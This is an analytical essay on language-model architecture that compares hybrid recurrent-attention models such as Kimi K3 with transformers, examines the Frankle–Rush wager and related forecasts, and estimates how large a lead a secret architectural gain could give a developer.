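The choice of recurrent layer has measurably affected other models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA raised MMLU-Pro scores by 5 points when the models wrote out their reasoning, and improved information extraction by 2 to 4 points. Gated DeltaNet is more capable than Lightning Attention, which MiniMax used, so MiniMax may have been even further behind KDA. But Ling 2.5, with roughly a trillion parameters, uses the same Lightning layers at the same ratio, which suggests that at least one other developer found the combination good enough.

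The companies also judged the designs by different standards. Sun described efficient attention only as a way to save compute, and thought that developers who wanted to learn more from each token should look elsewhere. By that standard, a hybrid that only matched full attention would have been worth using only if it were cheaper to run, and MiniMax lacked the software to achieve that. Moonshot's experiments had shown a lower loss as well as faster generation, so the company had two reasons to do the engineering.

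MiniMax needed the savings less than Moonshot did. It had made M2 cheaper mainly by reducing the active parameters from 46 billion to 9.8 billion, and M2 read at most 192,000 tokens at a time. Moonshot was planning for a million tokens, where full attention takes far more compute. Kimi Linear also came out in the same month as M2, too late for MiniMax to consider KDA for that model.

Nobody outside the two companies can say which of these reasons mattered most. MiniMax hasn't published a large test of KDA, and Moonshot hasn't published one of Lightning Attention. Each company's decision may have been right for the layer and the software it had.

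### Other large models

AI21, an Israeli company, built a very large hybrid before either of them. Its Jamba 1.5 Large, from August 2024, combined Mamba with attention in the same seven-to-one ratio that MiniMax later used. The table compares it with some later models, including three without recurrent layers, and counts only the layers that move information between tokens.

| Model | Released | Parameters (active) | Layers |
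|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba 1.5 Large | August 2024 | 398 billion (94 billion) | 63 Mamba, 9 attention |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | January 2025 | 456 billion (46 billion) | 70 Lightning Attention, 10 attention |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 80 billion (3 billion) | 36 Gated DeltaNet, 12 attention |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | 230 billion (10 billion) | 62 attention |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | about 30 billion (3 billion) | 23 Mamba-2, 6 attention |
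| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 61 sparse attention |
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | February 2026 | 397 billion (17 billion) | 45 Gated DeltaNet, 15 attention |
| Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | 120 billion (12 billion) | 40 Mamba-2, 8 attention |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | compressed and sparse attention |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 69 KDA, 24 latent attention |
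| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 69 KDA, 24 sparse attention |

Alibaba reused the Qwen3-Next design in Qwen3.5, which is five times as large. KDA has also spread beyond Moonshot. Raschka lists it in GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that combines KDA with latent and sparse attention, much as K3.1 Pro does. Moonshot had published the method and the code, so a competitor could adopt KDA without repeating the research.

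DeepSeek has stuck with attention. GenAI Assembling describes DeepSeek's V4 as an effort to process million-token texts efficiently and Moonshot's K3 as a bet on a much larger training run. K3 also activates more than twice as many parameters per token as V4-Pro. Because the two models differ in much more than their attention layers, their relative scores are a poor guide to which design is better.

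### What the closed developers disclose

Outsiders know far less about the leading closed models. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described the model as transformer-style but withheld its size, hardware and training method. Google has been slightly more open, describing Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 as mixture-of-experts transformers. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its Claude models but has traditionally disclosed even less about their architecture.

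OpenAI and Google have also released open-weight models, which give some idea of what their researchers were using. OpenAI's gpt-oss, from 2025, alternates between full attention and sliding windows of 128 tokens. Google's Gemma 3 has five sliding-window layers for every layer of full attention. Sun wrote that the structure of gpt-oss surprised MiniMax, which had rejected a similar design. But a company's best models may use a different architecture from its open-weight models.

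These disclosures don't establish whether GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the current Claude models contain recurrent layers. Even a model described as a "transformer" could contain them, since a hybrid leaves most of a transformer unchanged and a developer could reasonably call it one. K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5, which may be a conventional transformer, a model with sparse attention or another hybrid.

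## Have hybrids replaced the transformer or joined it?

Kimi K3 has about three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and it performed nearly as well as the best closed models. Some people would call it a transformer with more efficient parts, and others a sign that the transformer is being replaced. A public wager between two researchers, due on January 1, 2027, could depend on which view is right.

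### The Frankle–Rush wager

Jonathan Frankle of the model-training company MosaicML bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Hugging Face that the transformer would still be ahead on that date. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market based on the wager, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still holds "the state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks" in natural language processing.

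Rush explained his side to Chris Potts in the CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode* (2022). While writing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, he had concluded that their core structure hadn't changed in any important way. Datasets and pre-training had improved, but code from 2017 still looked much like current code, and he wondered whether that would be true in another five years. He was also interested in S4, the state-space model that later led to Mamba. He hoped that someone like its co-inventor Albert Gu, working in a lab with a small budget, could invent something radically new. He thought it would be quite a coincidence if the architecture that ran fastest on existing chips were also the smartest.

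Even so, Rush expected to lose the wager, which he called as much a bet on the sociology of science as on language processing. Developers have to plan very large training runs years ahead, so he thought they would avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed. He also expected chip companies to build hardware around the transformer because it worked, which would make alternatives harder to explore.

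Frankle gave his reasons in another podcast interview, Gradient Dissent's *Jonathan Frankle*. He expected the transformer to last, as convolutional networks had for a very long time in computer vision, because simple ideas that work this well are hard to find. Researchers had tried many replacements for attention, but none had supplanted it. He added that attention used so little compute compared with the feed-forward layers of a large model that there was little reason to replace it.

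That last reason has weakened as texts have grown longer. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, comparing tokens takes 4% of a very wide transformer's computation at 8,192 tokens and 84% at a million. Frankle was right about the texts that most models handled at the time, but developers of long-context models have since had a strong reason to look for a method that needs less computation.

According to TubeGraph's summary of a later podcast, Frankle was still confident. He considered it "ahistorical" to expect something to far outperform the transformer, because it took roughly a generation to get from the LSTM to the transformer and science tends to consolidate for a long time after each big leap. This is a reasonable default, but it rests on a single interval between two architectures. He also conceded that the LSTM might have done much better if the field had focused on scaling it.

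### What counts as transformer-like?

Rush and Frankle apparently left part of the definition unsettled. When Potts asked Rush whether a diffusion model (one that generates its output by gradually removing noise) would count as something new, Rush wasn't sure. He said that if such a model consisted mostly of transformer blocks, he would have to discuss it with Frankle. A Manifold user later asked Rush about mixtures of experts and reported his answer that a model whose experts are transformers is itself a transformer. Another user asked about hybrids such as Jamba, but neither Rush nor Frankle replied there.

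Their informal descriptions of the wager don't settle it either. Frankle said the bet was about the "go to way" to train language models, which suggests common practice more than top scores. Rush spoke of a "qualitatively different architecture" that would dominate the field. A hybrid would have to be both qualitatively different and dominant to fit Rush's description, and K3 is not clearly either.

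The wager may not depend on whether hybrids count as transformers. Closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still hold most of the top scores, and their developers disclose little about how they work. If those models are ordinary transformers, or transformers with sparse attention, Frankle wins whether or not K3 counts as a transformer. The definition matters only if some of the leading closed models are also hybrids, and Rush and Frankle might not know if they are.

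### The forecasts

Forecasters have mostly favoured Frankle's side, though by very different margins. Metaculus's *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), a question by users will_aldred and elifland, covers the same date. The forecast was 72% with 13 forecasters in October 2024, rose to 90% with 16 during 2025, and stood at 98% with 19 in November. The probability on the Manifold market for the wager was much lower, at 56% with 126 traders in August 2025 and 64% with 129 in April 2026.

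Disagreement about hybrids could explain this gap. Two other Manifold questions offer a partial check because they define their terms more carefully. *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* counts anything "still recognizable as a transformer with modifications", and resolves as No only for a change at least as large as the one from recurrent networks to transformers. In December 2025 it stood at 97%, with 70 traders. That is consistent with traders becoming confident once minor changes clearly don't affect the answer, but the question was also within weeks of closing, which left little time for surprises.

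The other question, Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, points the opposite way. It is about whether that model will have a transformer-like architecture, and its definition explicitly allows recurrent layers combined with self-attention. Hybrids should count, yet the price was only 63% in October 2025. The market had about ten traders and a later deadline, so the price doesn't mean much by itself, but it shows that a price in the sixties can occur without any dispute about hybrids.

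Thin trading probably explains much of this. Manifold users bet play money, and only three more joined the wager market between August 2025 and April 2026. One trader gave up a bet against the transformer for a reason unrelated to hybrids: they expected researchers to spend the next few years on reinforcement learning instead of new architectures. On Metaculus, the forecast rose in the same months that Alibaba and Moonshot released their first large hybrids. The forecasters must have either counted hybrids as transformers or thought them unlikely to take the lead. A list of key factors under the question included a challenger, the RWKV model Eagle 7B, but no hybrid.

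All these figures are older than Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, so they don't show whether its results changed anyone's mind.

### A transformer with cheaper layers

One argument for calling K3 a transformer is that Moonshot kept the transformer's basic structure. In a transformer, each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Layers that move information between tokens, often called mixing layers, alternate with feed-forward layers. K3's expert layers, a form of feed-forward layer, contain most of its 2.8 trillion parameters, and a quarter of its mixing layers still use attention.

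Researchers have also kept calling models "transformers" through many earlier changes to the mixing layers. Most people would still call OpenAI's gpt-oss, which uses sliding windows, and DeepSeek's V3.2, which uses sparse attention, transformers.

Olmo Hybrid is an even better example, because its recurrent layers replaced Olmo 3's sliding-window layers. Both kinds of layer have a fixed amount of memory, and both models rely on their remaining attention layers for long-range lookups. If Olmo 3 is a transformer, it seems arbitrary to say Olmo Hybrid isn't.

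The remaining attention layers also do work that the recurrent layers can't. In Nvidia's hybrid, four attention layers were enough to fix Mamba-2's trouble with looking up numbers in a phone book. On this view, recurrent layers have taken over the routine mixing of information across tokens, but hybrids still rely on attention for the function that made the transformer successful.

A weakness of this argument is that almost any gradual change could count as joining the transformer rather than replacing it. If developers replaced one more attention layer in each new model, every model would look much like the one before it, but the last would have no attention layers.

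### A replacement in progress

*Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer as a network designed to remove recurrence, but three-quarters of K3's mixing layers are recurrent.

The history of translation systems strengthens this argument. The LSTM translators of 2016 already had attention, so the main change in 2017 was to remove recurrence. Putting it back into most of the mixing layers looks like a similar-sized step in the opposite direction. Anyone who considers the first change a revolution should have a reason for calling the second minor. One possible reason is that the new recurrent layers train in parallel, as attention does, so they avoid the LSTM's main practical problem.

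K3 would also count as a substantial change by the informal test that led Rush to make the bet. He had noticed that someone with code from 2017 needed to learn almost nothing new about the core design to understand a model from 2022. To run K3, that person would have to learn about the delta rule, chunkwise training and saved copies of a recurrent state.

Some of the transformer's inventors have also moved on from it. The AI company Pathway announced a live debate, *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026), in San Francisco for May 5, 2026. It billed Łukasz Kaiser, one of the eight inventors, against a "post-transformer" side that included Llion Jones, another inventor, who is now at Sakana AI. The others on Jones's side were Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI and Adrian Kosowski, Pathway's chief scientist.

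Kaiser and Jones, who both helped design the transformer, disagree about its future. But the event was poor evidence about which architecture is better. Pathway develops a rival architecture called Dragon Hatchling, its chief executive was one of the two moderators, and the audience's applause, measured by a "clapometer", was to decide the winner. The announcement cited a Wall Street Journal prediction that post-transformers would rule AI in 2026. Hybrids did reach the top group of models that year, but they kept some attention and didn't take over.

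The share of attention in hybrids has shown little sign of falling so far, although one would expect it to fall if they were a stage on the way to fully recurrent models. Attention made up an eighth of the mixing layers in Jamba 1.5 Large in 2024 and about a quarter in K3 two years later, but in Nvidia's models it fell from 21% in Nemotron 3 Nano to 17% in Nemotron 3 Super. Developers seem to be looking for a good mixture rather than phasing attention out.

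K3.1 Pro fits this view better, since it no longer uses full attention. But it replaced full attention with sparse attention, which needs less compute, rather than with recurrence.

### A blurred distinction

The argument between these two views relies on a clear distinction between attention and recurrence, which overlap mathematically, as linear attention and Mamba-2 show. Whether a developer calls such a layer "attention" or "state-space" may depend mostly on which papers inspired it.

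This makes any strict definition hard to apply. The Manifold question about 2027 counts "kernelized attention" as self-attention if it keeps the core function. Katharopoulos and colleagues' linear attention is a method of this kind, so a model with no softmax attention might count as transformer-like. The same definition lists positional encoding as a core component, and K3 has none. A strict judge could therefore accept a pure linear-attention model with positional encoding and reject K3, which has 24 layers of real attention.

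The practical differences have narrowed too. DeepSeek's V4 loses some detail when it compresses old tokens, while the saved copies of K3's recurrent state take up more memory as a text gets longer.

Attention is still much better at recall, so the layers aren't interchangeable despite their shared mathematics. How much of the text a model keeps, and in how much detail, is a better guide to its behavior than whether it counts as a transformer.

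### Gradual adoption and the leapfrog question

The most important fact for judging the risk of a leapfrog is that developers can replace the mixing layers and keep almost everything else. A company with a good transformer already has most of what it needs to build a hybrid, including its data, its expert layers and much of its training software, though it still has to solve problems with precision and caching, as MiniMax found.

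Calling hybrids a "replacement" wouldn't change this. If every leading developer switched to hybrids at about the same time next year, and everyone agreed that the transformer was finished, Rush might deserve to win his bet, but no company would have gained much of a lead. A company could also leapfrog everyone else by finding a new form of attention that cut compute 50-fold and keeping it secret. Frankle would then win the bet, because the model would still be a transformer.

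Hybrids spread at least as quickly as the transformer did, so speed alone doesn't separate the two cases either. The first hybrid with about 400 billion parameters, Jamba 1.5 Large, came out 23 months before K3, while the transformer took about two and a half years to displace the LSTM. But hybrids had a smaller advantage, and competitors had plenty of warning. Moonshot published Kimi Linear about nine months before it released K3, and even a 1.7× saving equals less than five months of growth in training compute. A competitor that ignored the new design for those nine months could still have caught up by training a larger model on its usual schedule.

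## Could a developer be hiding a large architectural gain?

Every matched test so far has compared published designs. A developer could have found a better one and kept it secret. How much that would matter depends on how easily outsiders could miss the gain and how quickly their own models are improving.

### What a large laboratory could learn first

The best argument for a hidden gain is that large developers can afford experiments nobody else can. The largest public matched comparison, Olmo Hybrid's main run, used about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs per model. If frontier runs have reached roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs, as the growth in compute since Llama 3.1 405B suggests, a leading developer could train two matched models with 1% of that compute each, about 40 times what each Olmo Hybrid model used. A gain that grows with scale might show up only at that size. Gundlach and colleagues infer from their results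 that algorithmic progress has helped developers with big compute budgets more than those with small ones.

The leading closed developers also say little about their architectures, and at least one is protecting research results it considers valuable. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

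Some of this progress was invisible from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace. Including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7× to 1.9× and made that explanation untenable.

But a faster pace doesn't imply a new architecture, and the public can't know whether the redacted evidence concerns architecture. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of it. METR's estimate of the acceleration is also imprecise, ranging from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4× when the analysis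 includes other companies' models.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He expects that as AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company gave them more compute for experiments. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%, and doubling the pace that way would take about 3.5 times as much labour. Under either account, the speed-up could come from many ordinary improvements, though faster research also makes it more likely that someone finds an unusual one.

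### Altman's prediction

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told students at Stanford that he would bet on a new architecture bringing "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs", as quoted in Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. He was speaking at the opening of TreeHacks, a student hackathon, on February 14, 2026, to an audience of more than 1,000, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026).

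Altman was suggesting where ambitious researchers should look, with AI's help. He didn't claim to have found such an architecture, as Marcus notes in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. If OpenAI had already found one and wanted to keep it secret, telling a roomful of programmers to search for it would have been odd. Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling, took the remark as a retreat from scaling, but that looks doubtful because Altman later called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. A language model with a new architecture would still be a language model, so he can consistently believe in both scaling language models and searching for a new architecture.

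The published gains from automated searches are far smaller than the one Dubach has in mind. He describes two searches. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and tests programs, made one component of Gemini's software 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released a script that lets an AI agent edit training code, run five-minute experiments and keep what works. It found about 20 improvements that carried over to larger models and together reduced the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. A search that relies on five-minute experiments would probably discard a design whose advantage appears only in large training runs. The big laboratories can search with better models and longer experiments, so they might find larger gains.

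### From a gain to a lead

A compute-equivalent gain can be converted into time. Suppose a rival's effective compute, meaning its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software, grows by a factor r each year. A developer with a secret gain of G is then ahead by

lead in years = ln G / ln r

If software efficiency improves 3× a year and training compute stays fixed, a rival needs about 7.6 months (ln 2 / ln 3 years) to make up a 2× gain. If the rival's training compute also grows 4.1× a year, its effective compute grows 12.3× a year and the lead shrinks to 3.3 months. If both developers keep improving at that rate, the rival stays 3.3 months behind until it finds the same gain or an equally good one.

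The rate of software progress is the least certain number here. Ho's best guess in his essay for Epoch AI is 10× a year, and he reports an argument that the commonly used 3× is too conservative. Extrapolating from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments gives 2.23×. The lowest rate, 1.12×, applies if progress was nine times slower than Ho's earlier paper found, which Whitfill argued was possible. The table applies these rates to a 2× gain and to a 77× gain, which is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for the move from the LSTM to the transformer at 2017 compute levels.

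| Rivals' software progress per year | Lead from 2×, software only | Lead from 2×, with compute growth | Lead from 77×, software only | Lead from 77×, with compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12× | 6 years | 5.4 months | 38 years | 2.8 years |
| 2× | 12 months | 4.0 months | 6.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 2.23× | 10.4 months | 3.8 months | 5.4 years | 2.0 years |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 3.3 months | 4.0 years | 1.7 years |
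| 10× | 3.6 months | 2.2 months | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |

Slow software progress makes a secret gain look very valuable in the software-only columns, but it changes the other two columns much less, because rivals catch up mostly through growth in compute. Even if rivals' software stopped improving, a 2× gain would keep a developer ahead for only six months, and a 77× gain for about three years. If a shortage of chips or money halted the growth in compute, the lead from a secret gain would last far longer.

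An architectural gain that grows with scale would keep growing while it stayed secret, as training runs got larger. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have risen by about 63% a year. That rate would add a little over two months to a developer's lead for every year that rivals failed to copy the gain.

Still, 77× is a generous estimate of the gain from "another transformer", because the LSTM in that comparison had no attention. In 2017, the big transformer beat single-model translation systems that used at most about 6.5 times as much compute. If software improves 3× a year and compute grows 4.1× a year, a 6.5× gain equals nine months of combined progress.

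Better research in general can produce a lead of this kind without any single discovery. If one laboratory's software improved 9× in a year while everyone else's improved 3×, that laboratory would finish the year with a 3× advantage. This is larger than the saving in any of the main matched tests of hybrids, and is worth about five months.

### Why it would be hard to keep

The public record gives little reason to expect a gain near 77×. The best-measured savings from hybrids are below 2×, with no clear change in the exponent. Even with the small difference in exponents assumed in the earlier example, the saving would reach only about 2.5× at 10²⁷ FLOPs, worth less than four and a half months.

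Useful designs have also spread quickly. Alibaba released Qwen3-Next about nine months after the paper that introduced Gated DeltaNet, and Moonshot put DeepSeek's sparse attention into Kimi K3.1 Pro within roughly a year after it appeared. These cases are a biased sample because they exclude any designs that stayed secret. But researchers working on LSTMs, state-space models and linear attention reached similar designs from different starting points. If a secret improvement is a natural next step, another laboratory will probably find it too.

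Researchers also change employers and take what they know with them. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer and had co-led Gemini, Google's main family of models, left Google in June 2026 to lead architecture research at OpenAI. The Chinese business-news site 虎嗅网 reports in *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) that Google had brought him back less than two years earlier in a deal worth about $2.7 billion. His new job suggests that OpenAI thinks large architectural gains are worth looking for. His departure also shows how hard it is for a company to keep the people who know its methods, even after spending that much.

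A very large gain should also show up in products. If software progress is 3× a year and compute growth is 4.1× a year, a developer using a 77× gain would be 21 months ahead. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights in November, the model scored within three points of the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's index. A developer could be holding back its strongest model or using the gain to train ordinary models for much less money, but it is harder to believe that a company would give up most of a 21-month lead in such a competitive market. A three-month lead, though, would be indistinguishable from the normal differences between release dates.

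### Subquadratic's claims

The start-up Subquadratic provides a more open test, because it has built its business on a claimed architectural advance. It launched in May 2026 with $29 million in seed funding and a model, SubQ, that it said could read 12 million tokens at once. The largest models from OpenAI and Anthropic can read up to 1 million, according to Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*.

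There were good reasons to doubt that the company had found a general replacement for full attention. Its method, Subquadratic Sparse Attention (SSA), selects tokens by their content, as DeepSeek's does. The company says the selection step also scales linearly, whereas DeepSeek's and MiniMax's indexers compare every token with every earlier one. Dubach cites a proof that attention requires quadratic time unless a foundational conjecture in complexity theory is false, and another that every subquadratic alternative falls short on some tasks. Under those limits, a subquadratic method could still work well on most real documents, but it could not always match full attention.

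Subquadratic published more detail in June in *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026). The company started with an existing open-weight model rather than training one from scratch. It replaced the attention with SSA, lengthened the context in stages to 2 million tokens, and then trained the model on about a trillion tokens of books, documents and code. The model found a single fact in a 12-million-token text 98% of the time and scored 99.1% on RULER at 128,000 tokens. At a million tokens, SSA needed 64.5 times less computation than full attention.

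These results are good, but the tests and the baseline both favour SSA. Finding one fact is easier than telling it apart from similar ones, which Nvidia's Mamba-2 had failed to do. The baseline is also full attention rather than other sparse methods. MiniMax reports a 28.4-fold reduction in operations at a million tokens. If the two companies count operations in similar ways, SSA's advantage over published sparse attention may be closer to 2× than to 64×.

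SubQ 1.1 Small did respectably on general ability but trailed the leading models. It scored 85.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 93.2% for GPT-5.5 and 92% for Claude Opus 4.8. Subquadratic says that Appen, a company that supplies and evaluates AI data, independently verified the benchmark results. Verification makes the scores more believable, but it doesn't show how much SSA contributed to them, because much of SubQ's knowledge came from the open-weight model it was converted from. Comparing the two would be more informative.

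Subquadratic released its next model, Savant, on December 2 (*Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model*, 2026). Savant accepts 4 million tokens, a third of the length the company announced in May. Alex Whedon, the chief executive, told Dotson that he wanted customers to get used to 4 million first. The businesses he had worked with usually kept to 100,000 or 200,000 tokens even when a model accepted a million.

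Savant's speed fits the claim of linear scaling. It takes 10.3 seconds to produce its first token on a million-token prompt and 45 seconds on a 4-million-token prompt. That is 4.4 times as long for four times the text, whereas full attention would take up to 16 times as long at these lengths. Savant's scores look more ordinary, and the company compared it with other developers' smaller and mid-priced models.

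| Benchmark | Savant | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Gemini Hydrogen | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR (reasoning over several documents) | 84.5 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 72.3 | 84.2 |
| Fin-RATE (financial analysis) | 52.2 | 64.8 | 52.5 | 59.6 | 46.4 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 66.4 | 71.0 | 59.9 | not given | 66.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 92.4 | 95.6 | 89.6 | 96.8 | 90.5 |

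Savant came first only on the long-document test, by 0.3 points. It trailed Sonnet 5.5 on the other three tests. Subquadratic itself describes Savant as approaching Sonnet's intelligence at about Haiku's cost. That makes it a useful product but not a leap in capability.

### Cheaper long texts are not smarter models

Subquadratic says that the next generation of AI will come from "changing the scaling laws themselves". So far it has changed how the compute needed for attention grows with the length of a text, but its results don't show that SSA lowers the loss a model reaches with a given amount of training compute.

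Comparing tokens in attention takes about 84% of a very wide transformer's computation at a million tokens, so eliminating that step would reduce the total about sixfold. At 8,192 tokens, the step takes only 4%, and eliminating it would give a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.04×. Savant's 575-fold reduction at 4 million tokens applies to each attention layer, and it barely helps a developer training on short passages.

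Long contexts can still make a system more useful, since an agent can refer to its whole history. Subquadratic also says that efficient attention let it run more than 100 experiments while developing SubQ 1.1 Small, many of them on texts of several million tokens. Faster experiments might eventually lead to better models, but the company would need a matched training run to show that they had.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, made a larger claim in August 2024. It announced a model, LTM-2-mini, that could read 100 million tokens, or about 10 million lines of code. Magic said that at this length its method used roughly a thousandth of the compute per generated token that attention uses in Llama 3.1 405B, a transformer. Llama would also need about 50 terabytes of memory for the KV cache of one such text, more than 600 Nvidia H100 chips have. Magic's main evidence was a test called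 HashHop, in which a model follows chains of random strings through a long prompt. Magic released the test but not the architecture.

If the method had made models much more capable as well as cheaper to run on long texts, Magic would have had a large head start. More than two years later, the strongest models still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Magic may well have solved the retrieval problem it described, but that was evidently not enough to overtake them.

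### What outsiders would see

A low price is poor evidence of a more efficient architecture, because a developer could also charge less if it had fewer active parameters, cheaper chips, better caching or investors willing to cover its losses. A company with a secret saving could keep its prices unchanged and take the difference as profit, so the lack of a price cut is poor evidence that no such saving exists.

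Speed is a little more informative, since anyone can time a model on prompts of different lengths. If the time to the first token grows in proportion to prompt length, full attention probably doesn't account for most of the computation. But a hybrid, a compressed transformer and Savant could all produce nearly the same curve, and a provider can flatten it by assigning more chips to long requests. A very long context window doesn't distinguish these designs either, because all of them make one practical.

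The most direct sign of a hidden architectural gain would be unusually high capability per unit of training compute. But outsiders rarely know how much compute a closed model used, and better data, distillation or reinforcement learning can raise capability as a new architecture would. Even though METR had internal figures on training compute and interviewed staff, researchers still disagree about why Anthropic's progress sped up.

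After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, rumours spread that it used a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times before predicting the next one. This is recurrence in depth, rather than along the text as in a hybrid. *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a 2025 Google paper in which a network of k layers, looped L times, performed almost as well as an ordinary network of k × L layers on many reasoning tasks. Looping saves parameters but not necessarily compute, because each extra pass takes as much computation as a new set of layers would.

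Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the computation in the company's most advanced models, including Astra, was at most about twice as deep as in GPT-4. This made the rumoured change sound modest, but he didn't say whether Astra used loops.

A large jump on one benchmark can come from new training methods as easily as from a new architecture. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, reports that OpenAI's Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. That result alone doesn't show that OpenAI had found a successor to the transformer. On Artificial Analysis's broader indexes, Astra was at the frontier but not far ahead.
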